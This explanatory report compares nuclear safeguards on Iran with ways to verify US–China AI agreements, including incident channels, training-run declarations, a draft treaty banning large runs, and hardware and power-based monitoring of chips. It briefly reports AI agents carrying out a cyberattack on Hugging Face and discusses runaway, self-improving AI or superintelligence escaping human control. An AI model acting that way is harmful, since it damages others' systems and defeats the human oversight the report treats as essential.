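Iran, an NPT member, worked secretly on enrichment for years. An exiled opposition group exposed part of the programme in 2002, so detection again depended on outsiders. Sanctions and long negotiations led to a 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, stockpile no more than 300 kg of it, and use far fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

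Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges. With this access, the agency could hope to notice an attempt to build a bomb within days or weeks, which would have left most of the year for a response. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this extra verification at €10.4 million a year.

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. His administration objected that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. According to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports confirmed that Iran at first continued to comply, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits openly and in stages, enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional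 Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

Uranium enriched to 60% is most of the way to weapons grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, there are two other uranium atoms for every three of uranium-235, so the enrichment plant has already removed nearly all of the unwanted material.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). This contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured the stockpile as it grew, and the agency had verified all but 8 kg of it.

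Iran's record gives critics of verification only limited support. While the agreement held, Iran kept to limits that it disliked, and the United States was the first to abandon the deal. But Iran was less honest about its past. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found traces of uranium at places that it had never declared. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three such places had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had not given a technically credible explanation for the traces.

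### The strikes and what inspectors can still see

On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites, but did not accuse it of building a bomb. The same day, Iran informed the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

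The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also ended most inspections. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA's November 2025 report records visits that autumn to the Bushehr power station and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the bombed sites.

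On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. Its foreign minister complained that the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency suspended inspections.

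Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in June and again in September 2026. Bushehr accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared facilities and runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. Inspectors can watch the rest of Iran only from outside. In early 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium, but the images can't show what the vehicles were carrying. A single truck could move all the 60% uranium, which weighs about 650 kg in the chemical form Iran stored it in.

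The agency's standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not checked Iran's for almost 18 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to the stockpile. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost the ability to monitor their production in 2021.

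Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran may be using these complaints as cover for hiding uranium, but it also has reason to fear, as Iraq did in the 1990s, that inspectors' findings would help an attacker.

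The strikes were a far stronger response than North Korea ever faced, and they probably made it much harder for Iran to enrich uranium on a large scale. They also destroyed the best source of information about the uranium it already had. If that uranium survived and Iran has a small hidden plant, it could finish enriching it without rebuilding the large plants it lost. Outsiders can no longer estimate Iran's breakout time with much confidence.

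### Why the system works at all, and for whom

Nuclear safeguards are feasible partly because of the materials a bomb requires. Baker explains that obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb are relatively simple. The materials are also rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can measure them instead of having to judge what a scientist knows or intends. If inspectors can account for the material, they can be fairly sure that the country has no bomb, whatever designs it may have.

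Nuclear safeguards depend on a bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons.

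The five nuclear-weapon states are not subject to the same inspections as other member states. Each offers the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency may choose some to inspect. The inspectors check that no material leaves safeguards at those facilities without permission, but they have no mandate to look for secret weapons work. Even the other member states may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, if they first make an arrangement with the agency.

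States without nuclear weapons accept this unequal treatment for several reasons. Many worry most about their neighbours, and inspections assure each that the others are not building a bomb. Some have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Suppliers also require safeguards before selling reactors, fuel and specialised equipment, so a state that refuses inspectors can lose access to these supplies even if the Security Council does nothing.

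The arrangement has become harder to defend as the five modernise or enlarge their arsenals. NPT members review the treaty every five years, and Perry World House reports that their 2026 conference ended without agreement, even though the chair had cut the draft down to basic principles. The five also hold vetoes in the Security Council, so any one of them can block action against itself or a friendly state that the agency reports. Two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI, and an "IAEA for AI" would have to inspect both.

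## Three designs for an AI agreement and what each must verify

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI industry. In 2026 the two governments promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. Researchers have designed stricter agreements, which range from requiring the largest training runs to be declared to banning them. These agreements differ in what outsiders would need to see to verify compliance and in what a country would gain by cheating.

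### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After their Washington summit in September, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

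China's account of the summit went a little further, adding that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

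A government would cheat on the incident channel by not reporting an incident it should have. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. To prove a violation, the other government would have to show that an incident happened, that the accused government knew about it and that it was serious enough to report. Even showing that an incident happened can be hard. In 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thorbecke reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has wondered what would have happened if the company had not disclosed the attack.

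A government that keeps quiet about a runaway AI system avoids embarrassment and hides a weakness or a new ability. But if the system attacks a rival's networks, the rival may think the attack was deliberate. Both governments therefore have some reason to use the channel honestly, even though nobody checks.

The channel may not last. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were mismatched, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese sending political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration.

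### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A battery that shoots down incoming drones by itself would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

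"Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour has 12 seconds for each. The records would show that a person had approved every attack, although the software had in effect chosen every target. An outsider would have to see how an army makes decisions in combat to check the rule properly, including the settings of its command software and logs that the army itself keeps, and few armies would show a rival any of this.

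Observers outside the army would learn little from watching a drone. If it keeps attacking after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably acting alone, but a person may have picked the target before launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements, such as neutron readings, that trained experts can confirm independently. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and experts do not yet agree on how far to trust methods for tracing how a model reaches its outputs.

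A state that cheated would gain speed and weapons that keep working when communications fail. It could also obey the rule throughout peacetime, then let the software act alone on the first day of a war. Breakout would take roughly as long as changing a setting, so even good inspections could not give timely warning.

In November 2026 the 128 members of the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. The convention works by consensus, and Russia objected to a mandate that an overwhelming majority wanted, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*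 (2026). The members agreed only to start drafting, and will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force.

The United States had also opposed a timetable for binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war.

### Why the two governments have promised so little

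*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

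Xi has spoken more favourably of international rules, but he wants a say in writing them. In July he called for AI to remain "always under human control" while opposing "overstretching the national security concept", a reference to Washington's justification for its export controls. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Thorbecke argues that the two countries should keep safety talks separate from bargaining over tariffs and chips, so that neither can trade promises about shared dangers for commercial gains.

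That separation is difficult in practice. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

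### Reciprocal warning

Daley's proposed agreement would let the United States and China train models of any size if they declared the largest runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Daley does not say how large a run must be before these rules apply.

Cheating would mean starting a large run without declaring it, or declaring less compute than it used. A state might split a run among several data centres so that each part looked small, or use chips that the agreement did not cover. It might also rent computers in a third country, so Daley expects that a working agreement would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

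To catch such a cheat, outsiders need to know how many chips each country has and where they are. They must also distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. They do not need to know what the new model can do.

The cheat would gain only surprise, since it could have trained the same model legally by declaring it. In the inspection game, a smaller gain lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Late detection also has some value. If the other side discovers a 100-day training run on day 60, it still has 40 days' warning before the model is finished. Under a ban, the same discovery might come too late to stop the cheat.

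The harder problem is getting the leading country to sign. It must not expect its lead to become permanent, and Daley adds that the harm from an emergency response to a surprise must outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

Suppose a surprise breakthrough by the rival would force the leader into an emergency programme costing 100, and declarations cut the yearly chance of this from 20% to 5%. Warning is then worth 15 a year. If keeping its own runs secret is worth 10 to the leader, because rivals take a few months longer to catch up, it should sign. But if a permanent monopoly would be worth 1,000, and secrecy adds one percentage point to the leader's chance of winning it, secrecy is worth another 10. The total of 20 exceeds the value of warning, so the leader should refuse.

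A small chance of a lasting monopoly can therefore outweigh a large benefit from warning. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". An American government that took this literally would have little reason to declare its runs, however good the monitoring. But a government whose rival may have secret projects can't be certain that it leads, and that doubt is a reason to want declarations.

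Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. The Reagan administration had no such plan when it found the Krasnoyarsk radar. Daley also warns that domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more monitoring. More monitoring would expose more secrets, so trying to reassure one country's critics could drive the other country out of the agreement.

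### Testing a model before its release

A rival can learn from a declaration how much compute went into a model but not what the model can do. A stricter agreement could let companies train large models but require the models to pass tests before release. Baker imagined an earlier check, in which an independent auditor would approve high-risk training runs before they started. So far, Bessent has said only that the United States and China expect to exchange "best practices" for testing, which they could do without showing each other any results. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI report cited by Thorbecke.

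A company could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it planned to release, or by retraining the model after it passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has looked for ways to prevent this. Its *Summary* of its work on verification describes running the test in a protected part of a chip that can confirm the model's code and weights match those in use. But today's chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced government.

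A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but even when the testers are honest, the model may fail only because they asked in the wrong way. MIRI thinks AI is advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it.

The word "release" leaves another gap, because a company could keep a dangerous model for its own research, or give it to its government's army, without releasing it to anyone else. To close that gap, an agreement would have to require testing as soon as training ended. Inspectors would then need to know about every large training run, as under Daley's proposal.

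### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft treaty. They work at MIRI and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, while researchers looked for ways to make it safe.

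The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits compute instead. The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but they say no one can confidently predict that before training.

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No declaration or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance declaration, approval and monitoring |
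| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the treaty would allow. A run on 10,000 chips for 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier, would use about 35 times the limit. The treaty would let a new technical body authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

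American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site for any run in the middle band and approve it in writing. The developer would have to report all its code and training data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also require tests of finished models, mainly to learn whether the compute limits were still low enough.

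The treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. The INF Treaty's counting rules shifted the burden of proof in a similar way.

### Registering the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to keep them at a declared site under monitoring. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few individuals. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of these clusters with their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors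 confirmed their destruction.

The authors chose the number 16 to fit the compute limits. They assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training. Sixteen chips would then take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster just below the size limit could train a small model without permission, but training a forbidden one would take far longer.

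Larger hidden clusters are the main worry. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, the forbidden level is within reach of clusters that agencies might miss:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
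|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months |

A cheat could therefore break the ban with a cluster that nobody found. By Nitze's standard this might not matter much, since companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. To train a model with 100 times that much compute within a few months, the cheat would need about 10,000 chips, which outsiders would have a fair chance of finding. This reasoning holds only while powerful models still need that much compute.

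### Limits on research

That is why the draft also restricts research. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, by two-thirds each year according to an estimate the authors cite. After three years at that pace, a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP would need less than 4 × 10²² FLOP, and sixteen unregistered chips could train it in about 27 days instead of two years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

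The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

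Inspectors would have to find out what people were working on. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of a group that small, although its members would find the surveillance unpleasant.

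The draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice if they found a different way to build AI. Inspectors could not measure a forbidden idea as they measure plutonium. The draft therefore relies on whistleblowers and would require governments to offer them asylum.

### Who decides that a country has cheated

An executive council would run the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. All its active decisions, including whether to order a challenge inspection, would need consensus. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could block the inspection, and the United States could do the same for its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, it takes 31 of the 41 council members to block a challenge inspection.

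The same rule would apply to a formal finding that one of the two countries had broken the treaty. Both countries would also run their own verification efforts and receive everything the technical body learns, which would partly make up for this rule. If the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to 108 hours under the chemical weapons treaty.

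The draft also lets governments act without the council's approval. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force to stop it. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that states already have a right to defend themselves, and that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent.

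Leaving would be difficult too. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, twice what the ABM Treaty required, and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment in that time. It would still be a legitimate target afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might restrain a small country, but a great power determined to leave could ignore them. The proposal's mention of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT seems to reflect this risk.

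### Objections to the ban

The authors admit that no government was ready to sign in 2025 and that the treaty would give up America's lead. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and notifications of large training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of these steps, but it did not commit either government to further ones.

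As in the inspection game, the danger of losing control deters a government from cheating only if it believes the danger is real. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would expect a huge gain from building one, and the treaty would increase that gain by holding back its competitors. The ban would therefore need the best detection when the parties disagreed about the risk.

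Some critics would object that the draft is too lenient, because it leaves so many chips that a country could quit openly and quickly start a forbidden training run. The authors estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept the shorter breakout time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they believe that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the ban would be enough.

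Others worry about giving governments the power to track researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think the alternative would be worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This argument answers the objection only for readers who already think superintelligence is likely without a ban. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards, including a narrow legal mandate.

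The authors argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because once a dangerous model has been trained, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as prevent new training. The draft's monitoring plan assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. By September 2026, Thorbecke reported, AI systems' growing ability to improve themselves was causing new alarm. Inspectors might now have to judge what permitted models were working on, and the authors had warned that such checks would become harder, perhaps impossible, as AI advanced.

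### What an AI agreement has to observe

MIRI's summary divides verification into finding the chips, learning how their owners use them, and testing the resulting models. The other promises add several things to verify.

| What outsiders must observe | Current US–China promises | Reciprocal warning | Testing before release | Ban on large runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Yes | No | No | No |
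| How armies use AI in combat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Where the chips are and how many there are | No | Yes | To find hidden models | Yes |
| Whether the chips are training a model, and with how much compute | No | Yes | To find hidden models | Yes |
| What a finished model can do | No | No | Yes | To adjust the limits |
| Whether the model in use is the one tested | No | No | Yes | No |
| What researchers are working on | No | No | No | Yes |

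The promises Washington and Beijing have made depend on some of the hardest facts to observe. Reciprocal warning would require far more openness than the incident channel, but it depends mainly on chips and training runs, which leave more physical evidence for inspectors to count.

None of these agreements could recall a model whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, and their draft tries only to stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of further training.

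## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Inspectors looking at a rack of AI chips could count them but could not tell whether they were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might find out. It covers only AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, since monitoring smaller projects would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

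### Declared and undeclared computing

Under their plan, inspectors confirm that a country accurately described the computing it declared and that it did no other large-scale computing.

A declaration can be false, for example if a company reports that it trained a weather model when it trained a chatbot. It can also be accurate but describe something the agreement forbids, so inspectors need to test the declared model too. A country could also do undeclared work in a data centre that inspectors already monitor, or build one that they don't know about.

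A government that wanted to cheat would need only one of these routes. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of secret data centres, it would build a secret data centre and face a 30% risk of getting caught. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

One proposal uses six layers of evidence. Three rely on hardware (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). In a complete system, each layer could cover both tasks on its own, and the others would back it up.

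### Devices in and around the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could log every job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip, so the operator could not forge it. Nvidia, Huawei and other designers have built or announced related features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to evaluate AI confidentially.

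Under a treaty, the government that has a chip in its own laboratory may be the one trying to break the chip's security. Researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features several times. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Inspectors from the United States and China might also have to rely on chips from the other country's suppliers. Engineers have not yet produced a chip security design that both countries could vet, or software that can reliably identify a computing job whose owner has disguised the code.

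*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. The mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as a counter of operations inside the chip, are the least mature. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with.

The second layer monitors the data that chips constantly exchange while they train a model together. A network tap, a device on the cable between chips, records a sample of this traffic, which inspectors can compare with what the declared job should have sent. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres. Both countries would have to vet the design, since a tap could also be used to steal secrets, and the operator would have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic. The most informative traffic is the hardest to reach, because it passes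 between neighbouring chips through parts that manufacturers often build into the chip package. Manufacturers would have to redesign those parts to allow a tap there, and a tap farther out records less.

Power meters and similar sensors measure a chip from outside, so the operator cannot falsify the readings with software. They can show that a chip is busy but not what it is computing. Baker and colleagues therefore combine them with re-runs of the declared work. The operator submits its data, code and saved copies of the model from different points in training. Inspectors choose stretches of the training at random, repeat them on separate computers and check that the results nearly match. They then compare the total declared work with the power readings to see how much computing is unaccounted for.

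The most precise version would require making and installing millions of sensors, one on every AI chip. The two countries would also have to build secure computers for the re-runs, and researchers still need better tests to detect data and code that a cheat has designed to pass inspection.

### A compute account

How much precision inspectors need depends on the size of the data centre. Suppose that a declared data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs

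100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If inspectors can account for 95% of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, the remaining 5% is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP without building a secret site. Inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the computation to rule that out.

A secret cluster of 1,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The 5% error at the declared site is a bigger loophole, equivalent to 5,000 chips that nobody has to hide. The loophole grows with the number of declared chips. In a country with a million of them, 1% of the computing done in 90 days would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where measurement errors can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

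Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work would be consistent with the electricity the chips used. The energy needed for one operation varies with the kind of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, so a meter reading can't establish exactly how many operations a chip performed. An operator could do the declared work more efficiently than inspectors assumed and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

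With a power meter alone, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chips' capacity. The upper bound was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work could use less precise numbers that the chips process faster. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose the strictest other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% may be too much. Suppose that figure also held for the 100,000 chips in the account above, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that 40% of those operations were useful. The hidden work could then reach 1.8 × 10²⁵ useful FLOP in 90 days. Power readings with these restrictions could rule out a secret project as large as the declared one, but not a breach of the 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

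### Training disguised as ordinary use

Inspectors may not need to account for every operation if they can recognise training. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which inference does not do. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and found that this update was clearly visible in the current. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy.

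The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. Against three of the disguises, a detector that had not been trained on that disguise still caught at least 99% of the training. Against the fourth, it caught only 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding another test raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a detector only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, detectors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a stricter rule for which alarms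 to investigate.

Kimpson's method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. If the operator corrupts them, the detector can miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can test the detector on work they know is training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

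Inspectors might be able to detect a large training run even if they could only monitor a data centre's main power cable. During such a run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

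The best of the eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same held for large models, the extra computing would make a cheat's project harder to hide in other ways. But no one has tried the detector on a real data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm would also set it off.

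### Employees, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government could watch its engineers' phones and offices, so the plan would have companies regularly send staff to a nearby office controlled by inspectors, where a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Staff could read parts of their employer's declaration there and say privately whether it matched what they knew. Inspectors could also offer rewards for reports of violations. This requires little new technology, but governments would have to let their engineers talk to foreigners in private.

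Inspectors can interview people who have not volunteered information and look for contradictions. This works only if some of those people are bad at lying. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence services can look for violations using agents, intercepted messages and hacking, without the other country's permission. These services already exist, so this method needs the least preparation. But a government can struggle to persuade others that a country has cheated, because it often can't publish its evidence without exposing its sources. The United States had this problem with Russia's 9M729 missile.

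The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its size stayed secret for years, so an agreement shouldn't rely on large projects being exposed just because many people know about them. The programme's scientists had no protected way to talk to foreign inspectors, and a good whistleblower programme might have exposed it sooner. But an illegal AI project could use far fewer people, and it will need fewer still as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

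### What several layers achieve together

Suppose that three layers each catch half of all violations, and that their misses are independent. The chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. In the inspection game, deterring a cheat that would gain 100 if unseen and lose 30 if caught required a detection rate of 77%. The three layers together could therefore deter this cheat, even though no single layer could.

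In practice, layers may fail together. A project at a closed military base with a small, loyal staff might avoid the power meters, the whistleblower programme and the interviewers all at once. Suppose that a quarter of violations are like this. If each layer still catches half of all violations, it must catch two-thirds of the rest. Together the three catch

0.75 × (1 − (1/3)³) ≈ 72%,

which is no longer enough to deter the same cheat. If the layers always miss the same violations, three catch no more than one does, and the rate stays at 50%.

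Two power sensors in the same server room add less to verification than one sensor combined with an interview programme, because the same technician might disable both sensors. Interviews and other human sources also help protect the hardware checks, because a government needs engineers to build a secret weakness into a chip or swap a meter, and any of them might reveal it.

### Hidden data centres

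None of the sensors helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. The main clue visible from above is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, so it needs cooling towers that look too large for such a small building. In one test they cite, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

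| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 3 days |
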